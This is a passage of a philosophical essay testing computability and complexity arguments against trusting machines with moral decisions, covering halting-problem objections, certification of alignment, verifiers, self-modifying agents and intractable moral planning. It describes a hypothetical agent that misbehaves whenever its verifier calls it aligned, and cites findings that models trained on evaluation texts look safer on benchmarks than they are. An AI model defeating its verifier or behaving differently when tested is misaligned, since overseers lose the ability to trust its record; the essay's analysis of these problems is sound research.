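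2. A Moral Checking Machine would have to tell in advance whether the drone will find an answer. The halting problem rules out such a machine.
3. The drone may therefore go on searching without deciding, in which case its default action is to strike.
4. A human operator would always decide.

The first premise is fairly harmless, but it doesn't make the drone's question undecidable. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, and a drone with a fixed number of sensors and a few minutes to act can receive only finitely many inputs. If each input has a right answer, a table of those answers would be an algorithm, though an enormous one. To apply the halting problem here, somebody would need to turn every question about halting into a question about human shields, using a reduction like the one in Proposition 10. This is easy in the guard's case, where the moral question is about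 a program, but the drone has no program to judge.

The second premise makes the common mistake of applying a result about all programs to a single program. The drone's designers choose which program it runs, and they can choose one that is certain to finish. Passamonti's claim that machines are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them" is too strong, as one of his own examples shows. He gives finding all the primes between 1 and 1,000 as an example of a decidable problem. A program that solves it by trying every smaller number as a divisor needs fewer than a million divisions, and anyone can work this out before running it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects to a related argument on the same grounds, noting that people routinely predict some of the consequences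 of running specific code.

An agent can reach a decision without knowing beforehand that it will. People often start thinking about hard problems with no guarantee of an answer.

The third premise mentions a default action, which can take effect only if something ends the search, so a drone with a default does reach an outcome. The problem in the example is that this outcome is a strike on civilians. The drone's designers chose that default, and they could have programmed it to hold fire whenever it runs out of time. Holding fire may sometimes be wrong too, but the halting problem has no bearing on which default is better.

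The claims about the human operator and the drone rest on different standards for what counts as deciding. If an operator is still undecided when the opportunity passes, one might call not firing a decision. By the same generous standard, the drone also always decides, because its default takes effect when time runs out. If deciding means completing one's moral reasoning, the drone sometimes fails to decide, but so does an operator who has ten seconds and falls back on standing orders. Passamonti could say that a default strike isn't a moral judgment, which seems right, but following standing orders because there is no time to think isn't much of one either.

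### Making a machine stop

A programmer can make any program stop by adding a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps and a default action if it has no answer by then. This fully answers the objection that a machine may never decide, but not the argument of Englert and colleagues, who require the decision to be right. If the robot guard releases engineers when it has found no trap after a million steps, it will release some whose traps take longer to find. If it detains them instead, it will detain some who are innocent.

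Another reply is that real computers are not Turing machines, because their memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ states. If it receives no further input and hasn't stopped after 2ᴹ steps, it must have been in some state twice, and since it is deterministic it will repeat itself forever. So the halting problem for real computers is decidable, because we can run the program for 2ᴹ steps and see whether it has stopped.

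This method takes too long to be useful in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but even that many would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second. A megabit of memory, too little for most photographs, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. The paper adds that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. For halting, though, the extra memory is modest, since checking a computer with M bits of memory takes only M more bits to count the steps. The finite-memory reply does show that a real robot is limited by how long the computation takes rather than, strictly speaking, by undecidability, and people have that problem too.

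A single pass through an ordinary neural network seems to avoid the difficulty because it always ends. As Melo and colleagues explain, the network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations between input and output. A language model, however, makes a new pass for each token (a word or part of a word) until it produces a marker that ends the text. It isn't guaranteed to produce that marker, so operators set a maximum length.

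Models sometimes reach that maximum. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counted a response as looping if the same long sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Every reasoning model in the study sometimes looped, but larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that looping also varied with the type of request. The small model Qwen3-4B never looped when asked for prose, but looped in 21% of cases when asked for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%.

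An agent that repeatedly calls a language model can also run forever, even if each call ends. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system, which guarantees a finished output that somebody can judge. They are clear that this doesn't make the system's behaviour good.

### How often the hard cases come up

Since a counter makes some wrong answers unavoidable, it matters how many there will be. Englert and colleagues leave this question open in their Remark 12. They say that the cases their robot gets wrong "might or might not be rare and artificially construed", because undecidability is a worst-case notion.

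Hard cases are extremely rare among very small programs. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ six-state machines, and 1,094 are unresolved, or roughly one in 200 trillion. The true share is somewhat higher, because that count includes only one machine from each group of equivalent ones. But nobody would use a six-state machine to control a switch, and most of them do nothing interesting.

Programs that people wrote are better evidence. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether each of 2,328 programs from a software verification competition, some of them real-world code, stops on every possible input. This is close to the guard's question of whether the software is safe on every possible input. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "stops" verdicts that are correct with the share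 of stopping programs it identifies, and is 1 at best. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that sometimes don't, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well. Newer models have since replaced both.

The models were much worse at justifying their answers. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run forever, it gave a valid description of an endless run only 41% of the time. All the models also did worse on longer programs.

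These results suggest that a robot guard would usually be right about ordinary software. They give less assurance against the villainess, because she can look for a program that the guard will misjudge, just as she could with a human inspector.

### Deadlines, defaults and burdens of proof

Courts and regulators often have to act on questions they can't settle. Many legal systems limit how long the police can hold a suspect without charge. A criminal court only has to decide whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even if it can't establish what really happened. If the prosecution hasn't proved guilt, the court acquits. This procedure always ends in a verdict, but it acquits some people who are guilty.

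Drug regulators use the opposite default. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so some good drugs arrive late or never. The default in court depends on whether it is worse to jail an innocent person or free a guilty one, just as the default for drugs depends on whether it is worse to sell a harmful drug or withhold a useful one.

Englert and colleagues' guard would do better with both defaults. In their case, the guard must either release the engineer and let her install the switch or keep her in custody. A real guard could separate these decisions by releasing her after a reasonable time and leaving the switch uninstalled. She would go free unless there was evidence against her, and the switch would stay uninstalled until somebody showed that its software was harmless. This would protect the workmen even if the trap were an honest programming mistake,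 a possibility that Englert and colleagues set aside. Some harmless switches would go unused, but that is a much smaller injustice than detaining an innocent person forever.

A machine can follow rules of this kind as easily as a court can. The verification competition that Sultan and colleagues used has one built into its scoring. A correct "stops" earns 2 points and an incorrect one loses 32. A correct "may run forever" with a valid proof earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 16. "Unknown" scores 0, so abstaining is better unless an answer has more than a 94% chance of earning the points. Sultan and colleagues had each model answer ten times and counted any disagreement as "unknown". Under this rule, the model Qwen3-32B abstained on 23% of the programs, and its score rose from 225 to 2,895. The improvement came from abstaining when its answers conflicted, not from analysing programs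 any better.

Abstaining helps only if it leads to a sensible next step. In the guard's case, "unknown" could mean that the switch stays in its box, or that the engineer has to provide more evidence.

Englert and colleagues recommend putting the burden of proof on the manufacturers of intelligent machines, who would supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The robot then only has to check the proof. Finding a proof may take forever, but checking one takes a finite number of steps, so the robot can always finish. It lets the engineer install the switch if the proof is valid and refuses if it isn't. If the proof system is sound and the specification is correct, the robot never approves harmful software, even when the engineer is trying to deceive it.

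However, the robot will reject some harmless software. If every harmless program had a proof in the chosen system, a robot could search for a proof and test inputs at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. That would contradict Proposition 10. An engineer whose harmless software has no such proof would have to rewrite it in a form that does. Rejecting the original would still be a mistake if the robot must be right in every case, but safety regulators already accept mistakes of this kind.

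## Certifying in advance that an agent will behave well

Anyone who buys a machine that could hurt people is in much the same position as the guard with the engineer's switch. She wants to know before turning it on that it will never do harm. According to the second computability argument, nobody can tell her:

1. A machine deserves trust with moral decisions only if somebody can certify in advance that it will never do harm.
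2. Never doing harm is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has such a property.
4. So no machine deserves trust with moral decisions.

As stated, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the buyer cares about one particular machine, not every program. Some researchers try to close this gap by arguing that a sufficiently capable machine can run any program, so checking it amounts to checking them all. Others find a similar difficulty in checking a single neural network or a machine that rewrites itself. Even if one of these arguments works, the first premise still has to pass the parity test.

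### A machine that can run any program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) ask in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* whether people could safely control a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the brightest humans. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if program R would harm humans when given data D about the state of the world, and "false" otherwise. A controller would run R on D only if Harm returned "false".

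The proof that no such function can exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which can be built from any program T and any input I. HaltHarm runs T on I, which hurts nobody because T only computes. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out a fixed procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops on I, so a Harm function that was always right would solve the halting problem.

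This theorem is about all programs, but a further assumption extends it to a single one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, and that its data may include any program to simulate. Given suitable data, one fixed program can then behave like HaltHarm for any T and I. No algorithm can determine for all possible data whether that program will do harm, so the problem remains even if a buyer has only one machine to check.

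An ordinary laptop largely satisfies the same assumption, apart from its finite memory, since it runs whatever its owner installs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept the comparison, noting that billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and that people are confident in them for all practical purposes. They also accept that approximate methods might make the error rate of a harm check arbitrarily small, though not zero. They worry, reasonably, that this practical confidence may not extend to a superintelligence, but they agree that computability theory can't settle whether it does.

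CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. This reply is less reassuring now than it was in 2021, because the most autonomous agents write and execute their own code (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). Still, an agent that writes a program to sort a spreadsheet has chosen it for a purpose, and can stop it if it takes too long. CSER also warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it called a great potential source of risk, and it didn't claim that AI systems would be predictable in practice.

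The proof also requires the controller to decide before the program runs. HaltHarm does its harm through one identifiable procedure, so a controller that can't predict whether the program will ever reach that procedure can still block it when the program tries to run it. This would prevent the harm without solving the halting problem. Real harmful actions aren't labeled, so the controller would have to judge which actions are harmful. That may be very hard, but it is a different problem from predicting what a program will do.

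People can also run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Suppose a surgeon vows to work through Antihydra by hand and to attack a colleague if it ever stops. If she lives as long as the calculation needs, nobody today can certify that she will never attack anyone. There is a similar vow for every other program, and no algorithm can sort the dangerous vows from the harmless ones. This is a poor reason to distrust surgeons, because surgeons don't make such vows. CSER makes the same point about people in general, who could carry out any program but have reasons for the ones they choose.

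### Properties outside Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that many properties people want in a machine also concern how it computes, so the theorem may not apply to them.

Fox defines a trait as any collection of Turing machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every machine that computes the same function has it too. All other traits are syntactic. He proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, which is Rice's theorem in his terms. Some syntactic traits are decidable and others are not. An algorithm can count a machine's states, but no algorithm can decide whether a machine both has an even number of states and stops on every input. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any machine stops on every input, after adding an unused state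 to machines with an odd number of states, and that problem is undecidable.

Any trait that includes a speed requirement is syntactic, because useless loops can slow a machine down without changing its answers. Fox uses this to dispute a second claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent. He conjectures that intelligence requires answering within some time limit, since a version of ChatGPT that took a year to write each reply would seem less intelligent. If he is right, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable. The same might be true of morality if a moral agent has to act in time.

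Fox doesn't show that any of these traits is decidable, and a speed requirement doesn't guarantee that a trait is decidable. For the engineer's switch software, "runs within a given time limit and never diverts the trolley" is a syntactic trait, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, but a reduction like the one Englert and colleagues use shows that no algorithm can recognize it. Fox has found a mistake in one proof of impossibility, but another proof might still work.

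Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to robots either, because a robot doesn't produce a single output and stop. It keeps sensing, planning and acting, and always chooses its next action in finite time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) ask in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, a Utrecht University technical report, whether an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it act can always tell if it will follow a legal or ethical code.

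One proof shows that when robots have unlimited memory, no algorithm can tell for every robot whether its actions will always satisfy a given non-trivial property. A second, stronger result concerns how one robot treats another, and it holds even when memory is limited. No deterministic procedure, whether or not it is an algorithm, lets an observer judge this correctly every time, because for any such procedure somebody could design a robot that it would misjudge.

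The results assume that programmers can combine parts of existing programs into new ones, and that every valid program can run on some robot. The stronger result also assumes a list of exceptional situations in which a robot can act well or badly, and in which a message from another robot may influence it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's examples include operating theatres and traffic lights. The results do not rule out certifying one particular robot, or using a procedure that involves chance and is usually right. A more restrictive programming language might also exclude the robots that make general certification impossible.

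Melo and colleagues describe an agent of this type, which works like program D in the halting proof. It runs a copy of the verifier on itself. If the verdict is "aligned", meaning that the agent does what its specification requires, the agent misbehaves, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves perfectly.

People can also defy a prediction about themselves once they know it. If a medical board announces its predictions, it can't be right about a doctor who is determined to prove it wrong. The board can still avoid certifying anyone dangerous by refusing her a licence, even though she will then behave well. Refusing to certify a program that contains a copy of its own verifier would do even less harm.

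### Certifying a neural network

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers systems closer to those in use and argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it finishes in polynomial time.

The first of two theorems is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, checking a property over all inputs is NP-hard, so the result assumes that P ≠ NP. For architectures that can simulate every Turing machine, Rice's theorem applies and no amount of time is enough. Agarwal points out that deployed language models can't strictly simulate every Turing machine, because they work with limited text and finite numerical precision. For them, as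 for other real computers, the obstacle is computing time.

The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, which means a threshold of at most 0.05. If a verifier tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a system with threshold 0.04 and one with threshold 0.06 both output 1 every time. Only the first is aligned, so a sound verifier has to reject both. More tests can shrink the gaps between tested inputs, but n tests always leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more.

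But a verifier that could read the threshold would need only one comparison. The proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, although Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. So the theorem holds for verifiers that can only try inputs, not for every fast verifier. The first theorem is still enough to establish that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable.

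Examiners of people can only ask questions. A medical board can't look up a surgeon's threshold for taking a risk. It asks her a limited number of questions, and two candidates can give identical answers but act differently in a case that nobody asked about. An inspector of a neural network can ask the same questions and also examine the numbers inside it. On this point, the theorem is a stronger objection to certifying people than to certifying machines.

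Examining a network's weights has so far helped mainly with small networks. Agarwal trained one with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. Interval bound propagation, a sound method, then calculated a lower bound on the output across whole regions of the square. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the full square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This doesn't show that the network misbehaved, since the bounds become looser as the region grows.

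Agarwal describes what a verifier can do after giving up one of the three requirements. A verifier that gives up tractability can use exact solvers on networks of moderate size. One that gives up completeness can use a fast method to certify behaviour within a limited range of inputs. One that gives up soundness can run tests and estimate the chance of having passed a bad system, which is how developers currently evaluate language models.

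Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, reaches a similar result by assuming that a system is safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. Yao says that verifying this is coNP-complete, which means that a harmful input is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, but there is no known fast way to confirm that none exists.

Unlike most authors in this debate, Yao gives a reason for such a strict standard. More capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer failures, and the tolerable error rate approaches zero as capability grows without limit. This is a good argument for demanding more of powerful systems, but it doesn't justify demanding perfection, because the tolerable rate is still above zero at any particular level of capability.

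Yao also claims that no AI can be a safety-critical system in the engineering sense, because engineers have to list every way such a system can fail, and people use machine learning precisely where nobody can list all the rules. But this argument would also rule out surgeons. Hospitals let a surgeon operate even though nobody has listed every way she can fail or written down every rule she follows, and even though she learned much of her job from examples.

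### Machines that change themselves

A certificate might also go out of date if the agent modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and argues that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will still be safe after the next change. This is another application of Rice's theorem. He adds that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

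Gumbau Mezquita uses this to answer Melo and colleagues, who hope to make verification possible by building machines that always stop. He accepts that an inspector could in principle check one fixed machine with finite hardware, though the check might take impractically long. But he objects that the machine may later turn into a different one, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure.

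Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate, but this is too strong a claim about particular systems. A medical program could accept changes to itself only when a separate checker, which it can't alter, has verified a proof that the new version will still respect a dose limit. The program could go on learning new treatments and, if the proof system is sound, would never exceed the limit. It would reject some harmless changes because nobody could supply the proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but a less general program can still be very useful.

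People also change, and nobody first proves that they will still behave well afterwards. A surgeon may be less steady at 65 than she was at 35, and a month of combat can change how a soldier treats prisoners. Human supervision also stops at someone whom nobody supervises. Other judges hear appeals against a judge's decisions, but nobody certifies the highest court, whose decisions are final because appeals have to end somewhere.

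### How people earn trust without a certificate

No surgeon, judge or soldier has a certificate covering every future situation. A medical licence shows that a surgeon has completed her training and passed her exams. After that, a hospital relies on her record and on colleagues who can intervene, and her patients can sue if she is negligent. Even then, Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time of an action, not by how it turned out.

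So the first premise of the argument is false. If some of these people deserve trust, an agent can deserve trust without a guarantee that it will never do harm.

A defender might reply that the methods people use on each other won't work on machines. Fear of punishment restrains a surgeon but may not restrain a program. A good record is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts describing safety evaluations. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with testing can make a model look safer than it is. Großmann also warns that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

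These are serious reasons for caution, and Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that they become more serious with a superintelligence. But they would be just as serious if Rice's theorem were false. They concern how much we can learn from a test and how much damage a failure does, and both vary from one machine to another. Some also apply to people, who tend to drive more slowly past a speed camera. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a program, but it probably deters the company that sells it. Großmann wants whoever deploys an AI agent to remain identifiable and accountable for what it does.

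Großmann's paper draws on existing results, including those of Agarwal, Yao, and Alfonseca and colleagues, to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. It contains no new impossibility theorem, though its title suggests one. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable under restricted conditions. He recommends continuing to monitor AI systems and their effects on society instead of relying on one-time certification, and hospitals already treat surgeons in much the same way.

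### Designing machines so that proofs are possible

Machines have an advantage over people here, because programmers can replace a program that is too complicated to verify with a simpler one, but nobody can redesign a surgeon. This is why Englert and colleagues could ask manufacturers to supply a proof with their software.

Melo and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI. They would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, whereas developers usually train a model first and then try to find out whether it is aligned. This approach gives infinitely many verified systems without any method for sorting all programs into safe and unsafe.

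They also argue that if every AI system is guaranteed to stop, for example by a step counter, other properties become decidable, including alignment, because an inspector could in principle check every input. This holds only if the inputs are limited in length, unlike the signals to the engineer's switch. A fixed limit on the total number of steps is enough, because it also limits how much input the machine can read.

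Checking every input would usually take far too long, so Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. A program called a judge function checks each output before it leaves the system. If the output passes, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system substitutes a harmless output known to pass, such as a refusal. Every released output then meets the judge function's standard, however badly the network behaves, so the proof has to cover only the filter. The drawbacks are that the judge function must run every time and that a system that keeps refusing isn't much use.

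Similar safeguards can also constrain people. A speed limiter keeps a lorry below a certain speed whoever is driving, but that guarantee is about the lorry, not the driver. One can hope to prove something about how the agent itself makes decisions only when the agent is a machine.

*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* is a post about two papers accepted for a 2026 AI conference. One paper proves that aligning a system with "all human values" is intractable. The other offers guarantees for a much narrower property, corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. It also bounds how likely the agent is to fail when its learning or planning is imperfect. Because this kind of guarantee allows for mistakes, it avoids the demand for perfection that causes problems elsewhere.

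Such proofs are sometimes available for machines, so it is reasonable to ask for them even though nobody asks the same of people. A company that could cheaply have proved that its infusion pump never exceeds the maximum dose has little excuse for not doing so, but nobody blames a nurse for not offering a proof she can't give.

### What a proof covers when the moral property is hard to specify

A proof of this sort shows that software meets a specification, which somebody has to write in exact terms. That is easy for a rule like "the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in a day", but hard for "the pump never harms a patient", because harm depends on the patient. Ten milligrams could poison someone with failing kidneys, and the proof that the pump stays within its limit would still be valid.

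Alfonseca and colleagues end their paper with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A proof that the paw always delivers the exact sum requested would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out the son's death.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part of their filter is defining the judge function. If that function accepts something cruel, the filter will reliably let it through.

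Specifications that involve perception are especially difficult. Agarwal could describe the square of inputs with a few numbers, but nobody can do the same for the set of all camera images that show a civilian. The designers of an armed drone could prove that it never fires when its image classifier reports a civilian, but they would still have to measure how often the classifier misses one.

A specification may also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. No analysis of the system's code would have revealed the danger. Großmann makes the same criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that combines a specification with a model of the world and a verifier, because its guarantees depend on the quality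 of the specification and the model.

People also disagree about what the specification should be, and their views change over time, partly because of AI systems. Großmann discusses one response, which is to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process instead of with any single set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but notes that somebody then has to define a fair process.

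Designers can avoid some of these disputes by proving modest properties. Almost everyone agrees that a drug pump should not exceed its dose limit, whatever their other views on medical ethics. Courts also use modest rules. A judge may not hear a case against her own brother, and anyone can check whether she has obeyed. The rule removes one source of injustice with few drawbacks, though obeying it doesn't make her a just judge. Appeals can deal with some of the other sources.

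## Moral problems that take too long to solve

Complexity arguments are about moral choices where an algorithm could find the right answer but might not find it in time. For example, a judge knows at once whether the defendant is her brother, but it is much harder to work out which combination of sentence, treatment and supervision would do the most good, and she has to decide by the end of the hearing.

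Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, makes the case in most detail. He surveys dozens of results about the problems that different moral theories pose for a computer, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A perfect moral machine always does what its moral theory ideally requires, such as carrying out the plan with the best outcome.
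2. Most moral theories pose some problems that no algorithm can solve exactly, for every input, in polynomial time.
3. A machine that needs more than polynomial time will sometimes still be calculating when it has to act.
4. So no machine is morally perfect.

Stenseke advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow. He doesn't conclude that machines should stay out of ethics. A critic who wants to use his conclusion as an objection to machine ethics has to add that only a perfect machine would be reliable enough.

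### Finding the best plan

Stenseke begins with an agent that wants the best outcome. He simplifies its task by supplying an oracle that instantly gives the exact moral value of any action or plan, so the agent only has to find the action or plan with the highest value, without predicting anything.

Suppose the leader of a rescue team at a collapsed building can send in search dogs, bring in a digger, shut off the gas, or clear the road. In Stenseke's first problem, c1, she may choose only one of these actions. She asks the oracle about each action and picks the best, which takes four questions, or n questions for n actions. In c2, each action has several values, such as lives saved and fairness between the victims. If she can add the values up, she needs eight questions for two values, which is still very quick.

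In c3 she may choose up to two actions, and they can interfere with each other. Dogs and a digger are both useful, but dogs can't search properly while a digger is running. She therefore has to consider each pair of actions as well as each action on its own. Order may matter too, since sending in the digger first could kill the people the dogs would have found.

Problem c4 removes the limit of two. Four actions give 15 possible plans if order doesn't matter, because each action is either in or out and the empty plan doesn't count. If order matters, there are 64 plans, 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. In general, n actions give 2ⁿ − 1 unordered plans and about 2.7 times n! ordered ones, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

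| What the leader may choose | 4 actions | 10 actions | 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Up to two, order ignored | 10 | 55 | 465 |
| Up to two, order counts | 16 | 100 | 900 |
| Any number, order ignored | 15 | 1,023 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Any number, order counts | 64 | 9,864,100 | about 7 × 10³² |

Even a computer that checked a billion plans per second would need about 23 million billion years to get through all the ordered plans for 30 actions.

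No method can reduce the number of questions in c4. If the leader doesn't ask about every plan, one she skipped might be the best, since the oracle's answers about the others don't rule this out. This argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it would apply to any agent that learns about plans only by asking.

Real agents usually know more than that. The leader might have a score for each action and a bonus or penalty for each pair, which she could use to rule out many plans at once. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard even then, so if P ≠ NP, no method finds it quickly for every set of scores.

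### When the outcomes are uncertain

Without an oracle, the agent also has to work out what its actions are likely to cause. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it directly influences, with a probability for each possible value. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables leading up to a trolley accident, including whether it is raining and whether the station staff are stressed. The agent might use the network to calculate the probability that five people are in danger, given that today is a public holiday.

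Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, so a computer can check them all, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. If the hundred variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, a better method needs about 400 steps. For networks in general, though, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is estimating it to a guaranteed accuracy.

The situation may also change while the agent is deciding, and the agent may see only part of it. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts repeatedly, each action has uncertain effects, and each observation gives only partial information about the true state. With a fixed number of steps, finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit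 on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

Stenseke illustrates a related problem, the "restless bandit", with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters. Any unwatched child may be getting into trouble, so the manager has to keep deciding where to send the staff. Rescue services face the same problem when there are more collapsed buildings than crews. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

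### Following rules instead

Following rules might take less computation, since a machine could decide what to do with a single look-up in a table that gave the right action for every situation. But if the table described situations by 30 yes-or-no features, it would need more than a billion entries, and somebody would have to fill them in correctly.

The Golden Rule, which is to treat others as you would like them to treat you, is similar. Checking ten actions against ten of your own preferences takes 100 steps. Other people want different things, and checking the same actions against the preferences of a thousand people, with ten preferences each, takes 100,000 steps. A computer can do that easily, but finding out what the thousand people want is difficult.

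Time is also a problem when the agent looks for rules that would work well if everyone followed them. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. A correlated equilibrium, in which people act on shared signals such as traffic lights, is easier to find, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in most of the large games researchers have studied.

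Limited computing power doesn't always make conduct worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Perfectly rational players who know how many rounds they will play betray each other from the start. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

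A machine could also reason about its duties in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. Many such logics build on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where checking whether a formula is always true is typically PSPACE-complete. One version of deontic logic allows efficient reasoning, but it can express little more than that a simple fact or its negation is obligatory or permitted.

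### Checking a plan against a moral theory

An agent might let someone else suggest a plan and only check whether it is permissible. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how hard this check is under several moral principles. In their model, a plan is a sequence of actions, and both actions and outcomes have numerical moral values.

| Principle | When a plan is permissible | Difficulty of checking |
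|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not prevent any harm present at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Its actions are not bad in themselves, its aims are good, harm is not a means to them, and the outcome is good overall | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
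| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |

Checking whether a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle is hard because avoiding a harm may require leaving out several actions at once. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets to try. Lindner and colleagues prove that no fast general method exists (if P ≠ NP) by translating logical formulas into plans. Each variable becomes an action, and leaving out that action corresponds to making the variable false. The harm is avoidable if and only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem.

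Deontology is easy to check in the model because each action already has a value assigned to it. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley has a value of −1 and pulling a lever to divert one has a value of 0, so the program only has to look for negative numbers. Whoever assigned the values had already answered the difficult moral question, which is whether pushing is bad in itself.

In an earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) reached a different ranking, with consequentialism and deontology equally complex and hedonism simpler than both. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius) reports that, on Reynolds's analysis, both of the harder theories take exponential time in the worst case. The rankings differ because the researchers turned the theories into computational problems differently, and there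 is no agreed method for doing so. So a claim that deontology is "easier" than utilitarianism, or that morality as a whole is intractable, depends on how morality was formalized.

### Learning from examples

Virtue ethics emphasizes character and experience, and Stenseke treats the computation it requires as a learning problem. A machine might learn to recognize courage or fairness from examples instead of calculating outcomes.

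The no-free-lunch theorems limit what any learner can achieve. Stenseke gives the example of a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever method the program uses, it gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in another three, and none right in the last. Averaged over all eight sequences, it is right half the time, no better than guessing.

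This counts every sequence as equally likely, so past weather gives no information about future weather. A child could not learn right from wrong in such a world either. People and machines can learn only because the cases they meet have something in common and they start with suitable assumptions about what it is. Stenseke thinks the real difficulty for moral learning is justifying those assumptions.

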